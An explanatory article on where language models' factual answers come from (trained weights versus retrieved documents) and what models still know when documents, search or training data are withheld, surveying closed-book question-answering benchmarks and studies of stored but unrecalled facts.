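# What language models still know when search, documents or training data are withheld

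## Where a language model's answers come from

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to look up facts like birth dates, capital cities and drug doses. When a model answers correctly, either the text it was given contained the fact, or the model produced the fact from the numbers set during its training.

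A language model may lose an answer it took from a document when that document is removed, but it will keep an answer it learned in training. A developer who wants a model not to know something, for example because it is private or dangerous, therefore has to decide where to intervene, and that depends on how facts get into the model.

### How training leaves facts in the weights

Today's language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a weight. Weights are also called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Together they determine what the model outputs for any given input.

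Training sets these numbers. A training program runs an enormous collection of text past the model, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on why models get facts wrong, gives the quantity that training pushes down. For a single text it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

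where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is all the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights at once. $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

Suppose a model is being trained on the sentence "Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882", with "1882" treated as one token. If the model gives "1882" a probability of 1 in 100 after "January", that token adds $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, to the total. At a probability of one half, it would add only 0.7. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total. The model can become good at predicting the years that follow names only if its weights somehow encode which year goes with which name. It therefore learns facts as a by-product of predicting text, although nobody typed in Roosevelt's birth year and the model contains no table of dates.

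The sentence about Roosevelt comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Their model, Google's T5, learned by filling gaps in passages, whereas most current models learn by continuing passages, but the principle is the same.

Training on a single sentence teaches a language model very little. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented things, such as a fortieth government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained models and tracked the probability of the relevant words at each step. The probability jumped after each occurrence of the fact, then fell part of the way back as training moved on to other material. On their account, a model acquires a fact when the fact occurs often enough for small gains to accumulate faster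 than they fade. A fact can therefore be in the training text without the model learning it. Roberts and colleagues likewise note that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

The facts that a model can produce from its weights, with no supporting text in front of it, are its parametric knowledge.

Developers call this long first stage pre-training, and they usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model built to fill gaps in text, on pairs of questions and answers so that it would respond to "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" with a year. The year itself had to come from pre-training. Fine-tuning can also teach new facts, so anyone who wants to keep a fact out of a model has to keep it out of the fine-tuning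 data too.

### How a document supplies a fact

The context is the text a model is given when it answers: the question, any earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any added documents. In the formula above, the probability depends on the preceding text, $x_{<i}$, and the weights, $\theta$. Training changes $\theta$, while adding a document changes only $x_{<i}$. If an encyclopedia article on Roosevelt comes before the question, "1882" becomes a very probable answer because the number appears a few lines earlier. The effect disappears in a new conversation without the article.

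Retrieval automates this. A program fetches documents from the web or a database and puts them in the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its usual name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and used a neural network to turn every passage into a list of numbers. A second network did the same for each incoming question, and the system picked the five or ten passages whose numbers matched best. It then joined each passage to the question, end to end, and had the language model generate an answer from the combined text. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a passage and $y_{<i}$ the part of the answer already written, the next token has probability

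$$P(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}; \theta)$$

and the system combines the results over the passages, giving more say to those that matched the question better.

Because $z$ is ordinary text, people can inspect and replace it. If Peru gets a new president, someone can swap in a newer copy of Wikipedia, and the system can use the new name without retraining. Making the same change in the weights requires more training, as *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes in its comparison of the two approaches, though retrieval makes answers slower and contexts longer.

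A language model needs its weights to interpret a document in its context, and sometimes the weights also supply part of the answer. Lewis and colleagues give an example involving Hemingway. A retrieved passage steers the model towards the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but once the model has written "The Sun", it can finish the title from its weights without the passage. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) warns that models often ignore a document that conflicts with what they learned in training.

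### One question, with search and without

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for a search feature of the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a developer asks when the American mathematician Claude Shannon was born and includes the search tool in the request. The model first outputs a line announcing a search, then the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers, rather than the model, run the query and load what they find into the context, in this case the Wikipedia article on Shannon. With that text in its context, the model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and links to the article.

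When the same question is asked without the tool, the model's weights are unchanged, but its context holds only the question. The model generates whatever its weights make probable after such a question. Shannon founded information theory, and many web pages give his dates, so a large model will very likely produce the right one. The weights may hold almost nothing about an obscure engineer born in the same year, but the model may well produce a date anyway. Roberts and colleagues found that T5 tends to generate a realistic-looking answer when it lacks the fact. The answer also comes without a link, so a reader cannot tell a correct date from an invented one by looking at it.

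We can safely conclude that the answer without a link came from the model's weights, but the linked answer could have come from either Wikipedia or the weights. Anthropic lists established facts among the things Claude answers directly, and reserves search for matters that are recent, changing or outside the training data. Shannon's birth date is well established, so the model could probably have produced it without the article.

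Researchers have several ways to tell whether an answer came from a model's parameters or from the text it was given. One is to plant a false answer in that text. In an example from *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024), the experimenter puts the wrong answer "Milan" in the context, and a model that answers "Milan" has copied it from there. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies the model's output, counting whatever the supplied text entails as contextual and everything else as parametric. This is practical, but it would misclassify an invented birth date as parametric knowledge. The most direct way is to remove the documents and tools and see which questions the model still answers correctly. Researchers call this closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams, and call it open-book when the model has documents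 or tools.

Even in a closed-book setting, a model can add text to its own context. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompt a model to write out a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. They illustrate this with the tenth decimal of π. Hardly any textbooks state that it is 5, but many print "3.14159 26535", and a student who recites the string can count along it. The recited passage sits in the context like a retrieved document, but the model generates it entirely from its weights. Closed-book therefore means that the model receives no outside source material, and its performance may still depend on how someone asks the question.

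### Four removals

Information can be withheld from a language model in four ways. Two change only the context, and the other two affect the weights, one applied before training and one after.

A model's answer can come from **the documents in its context**. Removing the article that contains the answer, or keeping it out of the context, leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model has a search tool, it may also find the same fact on another page. For example, Anthropic lets developers block searches from using particular domains, but blocking Wikipedia would still leave other sites that give Shannon's birth date.

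Without a search tool, a language model cannot fetch anything, but it still has its weights and its context, which includes whatever the user types or pastes. A user can also find an article and paste it into the conversation, which gives the model the same text the tool would have fetched.

Developers can remove the relevant text from the training data before pre-training, which is called data filtering. They already remove duplicates and private details, for example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes examples containing dangerous knowledge among the things they can take out. The model still learns to use language from the remaining text, along with neighbouring subjects and anything the filter missed. It can also still use its context, so a user who supplies the missing article makes the fact available for that conversation. Because filtering happens before training,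 a developer who wants to remove another topic afterwards must either train again or change the finished weights.

**The knowledge in the finished weights.** The developer adjusts the weights of a model that has already learned a fact until it stops giving that fact. Researchers call this unlearning, or knowledge editing when they replace one fact with another. Search and context work as before. Nobody knows exactly where in the weights a fact is stored. Roberts and colleagues describe T5's knowledge as spread through its parameters in a way nobody can explain, and they conclude that they cannot explicitly remove any of it. Editing methods exist, but they can change too much or too little. Augenstein describes edits that change more than the editor intended and erase rarely mentioned facts, while *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) reports that edits fail to carry over to facts that follow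 logically from the edited one. The same paper notes that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer "B is A". If a model can learn one direction without the other, an edit to one may well leave the other unchanged. A model that no longer states a fact may also still hold traces of it, a concern that does not arise in the same way when the text was never in the training data.

### Who controls the search tool

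How the developer releases a model determines which of these removals are possible and who can make them. The model is separate from the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

The weights of a hosted model such as Claude stay on the company's servers, and users send their questions there. The company runs the search tool and can withdraw it for everyone at once. Its business customers decide whether to include the tool, how many searches to allow and which sites to block. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research* reported that an organisation can also manage access for all of its developers. The company cannot stop a customer from running a separate search and pasting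 in the results, but it can filter the model's inputs and outputs.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Whoever downloads it decides whether to connect a search engine, and the original developer cannot turn that search off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that released weights cannot be recalled, and anyone who has them can fine-tune them. Filters outside the model are of little use because the person running it can leave them out. The developer can therefore control only the training data and the weights, and only until release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary models.

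Which of the four removals limits what a model can state may depend on the kind of fact. Many pages repeat Roosevelt's birth year, while the name of Peru's president goes out of date. Some details appear in only one specialist article. Others aren't stated anywhere, but a careful reader could work them out by combining several pages that each look harmless.

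## T5 answers trivia questions without documents

Around 2020, programs that answered general-knowledge questions usually relied on retrieval from a collection such as Wikipedia. Roberts and colleagues tested how much T5 could answer without one, and named the task closed-book question answering. Their scores are now out of date. The largest T5 had about 11 billion parameters, whereas Elon Musk has put xAI's Grok 4 at 3 trillion, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. Researchers still run the same basic test, but they have changed the questions and the scoring, partly because of problems found in the original.

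### The 2020 experiment

The questions came from three public sets. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of queries that people typed into search engines, and TriviaQA comes from quiz-league websites. The sets also include supporting material, such as a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, but Roberts and colleagues used only the questions and answers.

The researchers fine-tuned T5 on the training questions and answers from each set, then tested it on other questions from the same set. T5 was given only the question and a short label for the task, and it generated each answer by taking the most probable token at every step.

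A program graded the answers by exact match. It converted the model's answer and the reference answers to lower case, removed articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gave a point only if the model's answer was then identical to one of the references. A wrong answer scored zero, the same as a blank, so leaving a blank could never score better than guessing.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last row is for Dense Passage Retrieval, a system from the same year that fetches Wikipedia passages and extracts answers from them.

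| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5-11B, extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Dense Passage Retrieval (open-book) | – | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

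T5's scores rose with every increase in size, but the gains varied by dataset. A model with fifty times as many parameters scored 18.5 points higher on TriviaQA but only 6.7 points higher on Natural Questions. With the extra training, T5 came within two points of the open-book system on WebQuestions and within seven on the other two datasets. A close variant of T5 scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, the best published result at the time.

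In ordinary T5 training, the gaps fall at random. For the extra training, Roberts and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences with a name or date blanked out, since quiz questions tend to ask for these. Training on the same sentences with random gaps brought no significant improvement. The facts were in the text both times, but the model learned more of them when it had to predict them. Roberts and colleagues also trained a T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone. Although every answer in Natural Questions appears in Wikipedia, this model did far worse than the one trained on the wider web, probably because Wikipedia is too small and the model overfitted to it.

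Exact match undercounts correct answers. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong and found that 93 were wrong. Twenty were right but worded differently from the reference answer, as when T5 gave an actress's full name in place of "Kate Mulgrew". Another 20 were correct answers missing from the reference list. The other 17 responded to questions with no fixed answer, such as who is the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. Correcting for these problems gave T5 a score of 57.8. That score isn't comparable with the open-book system's 41.5, because the same problems also lower open-book scores, though by less.

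### Reworded questions

T5 may have learned some of these answers from the fine-tuning questions, rather than learning them all in pre-training and only learning to respond to questions in fine-tuning. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) found that many test questions overlap with training questions. The standard random split between the two leaves no exact duplicates, but it does leave rewordings. For example, one test question asks who played Pink in "Pink Floyd The Wall", and one training question asks who played Pink in the movie "The Wall". Three annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset and found that 28–34% had a counterpart like this in the training questions. An automatic search showed that 58–72% of test questions shared an answer with some training question.

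They then scored several systems separately on each kind of question. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Reworded training question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with extra training | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads 100 Wikipedia passages) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
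| Lookup by shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The program in the last row finds the training question with the most similar wording and returns its answer. It has no other information, but it answers more than a fifth of the test questions correctly. T5 does much better overall, but its score falls from 77.2 on reworded questions to 9.4 when neither the question nor the answer appeared in fine-tuning.

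Copying from the fine-tuning data probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The last column mostly excludes common answers, such as countries and famous people, so its questions are about rarer things. Fusion-in-Decoder also loses half its score there, even though it has the documents. And T5 may have already learned the answers to some of the reworded questions in pre-training. T5 could therefore probably answer between 9.4% and 36.6% of Natural Questions, on exact match, from pre-training alone, and these data can't narrow that range much.

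### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

Another problem with the three sets is that nobody had checked which of their facts appeared in the model's pre-training text. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, avoided this problem by teaching the facts to BART, a model of the same general kind as T5. They used SQuAD, a question set in which every question has a matching Wikipedia passage and only about 1% of test questions repeat a training question. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions, BART answered 1.5% of the SQuAD test questions correctly, compared with 23–30% on the three other sets.

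Wang and colleagues next trained BART on the passages and tested whether it could reproduce them. They blanked out the words that answered the questions and had BART restore the passage, counting a blank as correct only if the words after it were also right. They then fine-tuned BART on questions about some of the passages and tested it on questions about the others. The earlier training had included the passages behind all the test questions. Human graders marked the answers.

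| Passages studied | Blanks restored | Test questions answered correctly | Number of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 30.0% | 10 |
| 160 | 72.6% | 6.5% | 93 |
| 547 | 66.3% | 6.9% | 306 |

The 30% in the first row is only three questions out of ten, so the lower rows are better evidence. In those rows, BART could fill in about 70% of the answers when given the rest of the passage, but it produced fewer than 7% of them when asked a question. Training on the passages had barely helped, since a BART without that training scored 4.3% and 4.9%. BART also got worse at filling in blanks as the number of passages grew, and with 6,020 passages it restored only 3.9% of them.

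One problem was that fine-tuning on questions disrupted what BART had learned, and its recitation score on the 160 passages fell from 72.6% to 10.9%. When Wang and colleagues added markers to distinguish passages from questions, the recitation score after fine-tuning was 51.4%, but BART still answered only 10.8% of the questions correctly. Training it to write out the relevant passage before its answer raised the share of correct answers to 20.4%. Asked what people often call Southern California for short, BART had replied "Southern California". After the new training, it reproduced the sentence containing "SoCal" and then gave the right answer.

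BART is a small, old model, and today's models answer far more questions. But the experiment shows that a model that can reproduce a passage may still fail to recall its facts when asked about them.

### Guesses, inferences and wrong answers

A model that gives the right answer in a closed-book test may never have stored that particular fact. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a newer set of 1,000 questions, includes one that asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model that has stored both birth dates can subtract them to get 30 years, even if a developer deleted every sentence giving the age gap from its training data. An automatic classifier flagged only 3.7% of the questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps.

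Guessing matters more for some questions than for others. The same set asks which famous drummer opened a fish-taco restaurant in Norco, California, and there are only so many famous drummers with ties to southern California. A model could name Travis Barker without ever having encountered the restaurant. It also asks for the day, month and year in which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. A random guess within the right century would succeed about once in 36,500 tries, so a correct reply of June 24, 1896 is good evidence that the model learned the date. (Multiple-choice tests, common in biology, leave far more room for guessing than either.)

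A model's wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact was missing from its training data. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Pythia for answers to TriviaQA questions. Earlier work had treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answered it correctly every time. They found that the training data contained the answer to 94.7% of the questions classified as unknown by that standard. The exact percentage is uncertain because they used a language model to judge whether a document held the answer, and it agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion. Showing that filtering kept a fact out of a model therefore requires checking the training data as well as the model's wrong answers.

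### How the test is run now

Current models answer plain questions without special fine-tuning, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) calls the older Natural Questions and TriviaQA sets saturated. The paper introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on which the leading models of the time scored below 50%. Its faults included wrong reference answers and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so Haas and colleagues cleaned it up to make SimpleQA Verified. They also favoured questions that three leading models had all missed, so a score of 50% on SimpleQA Verified doesn't mean that a model knows half of what people might ask it.

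SimpleQA Verified uses GPT-4.1 instead of exact match to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader accepts different wording and numbers within a stated range. For example, 103 km is correct for a cycle race whose reference length is 105 km. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted.

Haas and colleagues combine two percentages into an F1 score: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If $N$ is the number of questions, $A$ the number attempted and $C$ the number correct, their harmonic mean comes to

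$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

A guess with probability $p$ of being right adds 1 to $A$ and, on average, $p$ to $C$, so it raises the score only when $p$ is greater than $F_1/2$. A model scoring about 50% therefore gains from any guess with a better than one-in-four chance of being right, including guesses that are probably wrong.

Two models from 2025, tested without tools, show why it helps to report attempts separately. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and got 50.9% of all of them right. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 19.2% right. By plain accuracy, GPT-5 looks far more knowledgeable. On the questions they chose to attempt, the two were almost equal, at 53.8% and 54.1%. Claude may have lacked the other facts, or it may have held back answers that it could have given, and the scores don't tell us which. (With tools on, Haas and colleagues report near-perfect performance.)

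Other tests penalise errors directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models from −100 to 100 on 6,000 questions across 42 topics. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions do neither, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely right than wrong. The test also measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, which it calls the hallucination rate. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

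Google's closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, because models have very likely trained on Wikipedia. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to learn or recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data.

### Closed-book scores in 2026

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results without web search or other tools. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions written by people, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%. The other 27% were wrong, for a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 33. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Outsiders can't examine the questions, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than either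 score alone.

The broadest recent comparison is ElephantBench, from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026). Its 1,094 questions cover little-known facts on which published sources disagree. One asks for Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which one website gives as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27. The team started with web pages that a standard quality filter rejects, used a language model to find pairs that contradicted each other, and had GPT-5.6 Sol turn the contradictions into questions. Another model then looked for independent support for each account, and human reviewers made the final check.

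The models had no documents or tools. GPT-5.6 Sol graded a response as complete if it gave every documented answer, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong one. The table shows some of the 32 models that Pan and colleagues tested.

| Model (tools off) | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
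| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The failure column is the most relevant to withholding training data, because the questions came from pages that a developer's filter might well have removed, yet the best models still gave at least one documented answer about 98% of the time. But Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia also supported both answers. The facts are therefore less obscure than their original sources suggest, and removing one page does little when another states the same fact.

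The complete column is harder to interpret because a disagreement between sources is sometimes an error in one of them. A model that gives only the correct date then gets the same partial grade as one that has missed something important. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the questions, graded the answers and took the test, although it didn't come first.

The benchmark offers some evidence on how repetition affects recall. Since most developers don't publish their training data, Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each account in their own web collection. Outright failures were less common when more pages supported the more common account. For the rarer account, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. These are correlations based on a substitute for the training data, but they fit what Chang and colleagues saw when they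 inserted invented facts into training text.

Some of the missing accounts were probably already in the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers 14 percentage points more often when Pan and colleagues set its reasoning to high than when they turned it off or set it as low as the interface allowed. The model had the same weights in both settings and no outside source to consult.

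## Facts that models store but fail to recall

A closed-book score doesn't distinguish between facts a model never learned and facts it has in its weights but fails to recall when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by testing each fact both with the text that precedes it on Wikipedia and with plain questions. If a model can finish the Wikipedia passage but can't answer the questions, it has probably stored the fact but failed to recall it.

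### How WikiProfile tests a fact

Their running example is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. In one encoding test, the model receives an article that names the band, cut off just before the words "the Boardwalk", and completes the sentence, much as it did in training. Chat models sometimes finish a sentence sensibly without stating the fact being tested, so another test keeps the same text but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Many current models can generate text, called thinking or reasoning, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues switched this off for both tests, which gave the model less chance to deduce the answer.

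In the knowledge test, the models answered four questions without seeing the article, once with thinking off and once with thinking on. Two questions are direct, meaning they follow the order of the article, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The other two are reversed, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Each pair has one question worded much like the article and one worded more like an ordinary user's question.

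Every model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Vague and partly correct answers don't count either way. A model passes if the grade is above 0.5, so five right out of eight is enough and four is not. It encodes a fact if it passes either of the two encoding tests, and it knows the fact only if it passes all four questions.

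The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts and wrote the questions, with a web search to remove questions that had more than one right answer. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI produced about 4.5 million answers, including answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Calderon and colleagues then sorted each fact into one of five profiles for each model. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight models, and the two in the table have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

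| Profile | Passes with the article text | Passes the four plain questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
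| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, among the strongest at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts, according to the paper's results section and table; its introduction gives 25–33%. Within the Gemma family, the 27-billion-parameter model stored far more facts than the smallest model but had more than twice as many recall failures.

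### Reversed questions and rare facts

Chance alone would open some gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs one pass out of two for the former and four out of four for the latter. The reversed questions widen it. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. When the question follows the order of the article, then, GPT-5 misses about one encoded fact in six. The figure of roughly one in three comes from requiring all four passes. That standard makes sense if a model should count as knowing a fact only when it can use it from either end, but the smaller number is a better guide to how often an ordinary question fails. (Rewording made no measurable difference: none of 104 statistical comparisons between the two wordings was significant.)

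Calderon and colleagues argue that a model trained on "A is B" stores the link in both directions but has trouble recalling A when asked about B. Their evidence is that the difficulty disappears in multiple-choice questions. Given four options, models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reversed ones. Earlier researchers had often concluded from the recall failure that models learned the link in only one direction.

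A model that has only learned to recall the Boardwalk from Oasis could still pass the reversed multiple-choice question, because "Oasis" is among the options and the model can work forward from it. The result therefore shows that the fact is in the weights in some form, which is what matters for withholding, but it doesn't show whether the model stored it in both directions.

Models can also store rare facts that they fail to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. A test that used only direct questions would therefore greatly underestimate how many of the rare facts Gemini had learned.

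### Guessing from the article text

The article text may help a model guess the answer, in which case "encoded" is too strong a word. One passage describes Love and Money, a Glasgow band formed by three former members of Friends Again and a bassist, whom the model has to name. Few models would guess Bobby Paterson. The Boardwalk is easier to guess, since a passage that placed Oasis in Manchester would narrow the choice to that city's clubs. Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject guessable facts, but how well this works depends on how accurately Gemini judges what other models can guess.

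Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so most passages don't reveal the answer. But GPT-5 has learned far more about Manchester clubs and Scottish bands, and probably guesses better. A cleaner control would use passages about events after a model's training ended, where every success would have to come from guessing or inference.

But guessing can't explain the whole result. For 21.5% of the facts, GPT-5 passed all four plain questions once thinking was on, without seeing an article at any point. Those facts, or others it could derive them from, must have been in its weights. The doubtful cases are among the 12.2% recorded as recall failures. Not all of those are doubtful, because a fact is also recorded as a recall failure when the model answers the direct questions but misses a reversed one.

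*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a probe in which the experimenter supplies only the first token of the answer and the model has to produce the rest. As a control, the experimenter tries wrong first tokens, taken from answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. If the correct token helps more than the wrong ones, the hint alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

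Even if every encoded fact is genuine, the 95–98% figure applies only to Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose its opening paragraphs because models had very likely trained on them, and even the least visited pages in their sample are encyclopedia articles. Chang and colleagues' experiments with invented facts suggest that a model may never encode a detail that appears only once, in a specialist paper.

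### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. This is surprising because recalling that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk takes no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that two of eight attempts name the Boardwalk by luck where none did before. It might let the model infer the answer from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. Or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

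More varied answers can't be the main reason thinking helped, because it also made these models more consistently right over the eight attempts. Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking enabled correct answers for only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded, which suggests that the stored fact matters, but a model that lacks a fact about Oasis may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The Gemma models, which had no special training for thinking and were told to reason step by step, became less consistent, so their extra right answers may well have been luck.

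Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how thinking helps recall, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions a model answered correctly at least once. Thinking raised that number for every model and dataset, and nearly doubled it in one case, so it produced correct answers that repeated attempts without thinking had not. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, which is again evidence against inference as the explanation.

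Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this filler contains no information, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, and extending the filler beyond about 2,000 tokens reduced accuracy. No amount of filler matched real reasoning.

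The rest of the improvement came from the content of the reasoning. Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the context with thinking off. The model again answered Birendra. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling the earlier kings had made the next one easier to recall, much as reciting the digits of π makes the next digit easier to recall in the example from Sun and colleagues.

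The same mechanism can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When all the checkable facts in its reasoning were true, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

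A model's default reasoning doesn't retrieve every fact it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled facts best when explicitly told to think step by step, and that further training can improve a model's ability to retrieve what it has stored. A model's score on a test of stored facts can therefore rise after training that added none of those facts.

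### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

WikiProfile evaluates a model by its outputs. An earlier study, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), examined hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model computes before producing an output. The researchers tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it.

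They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. The external scores use only the probabilities a model assigns to its output, such as how likely it is to generate the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states and estimates whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on separate questions. For each method, they measured knowledge of a question as

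$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

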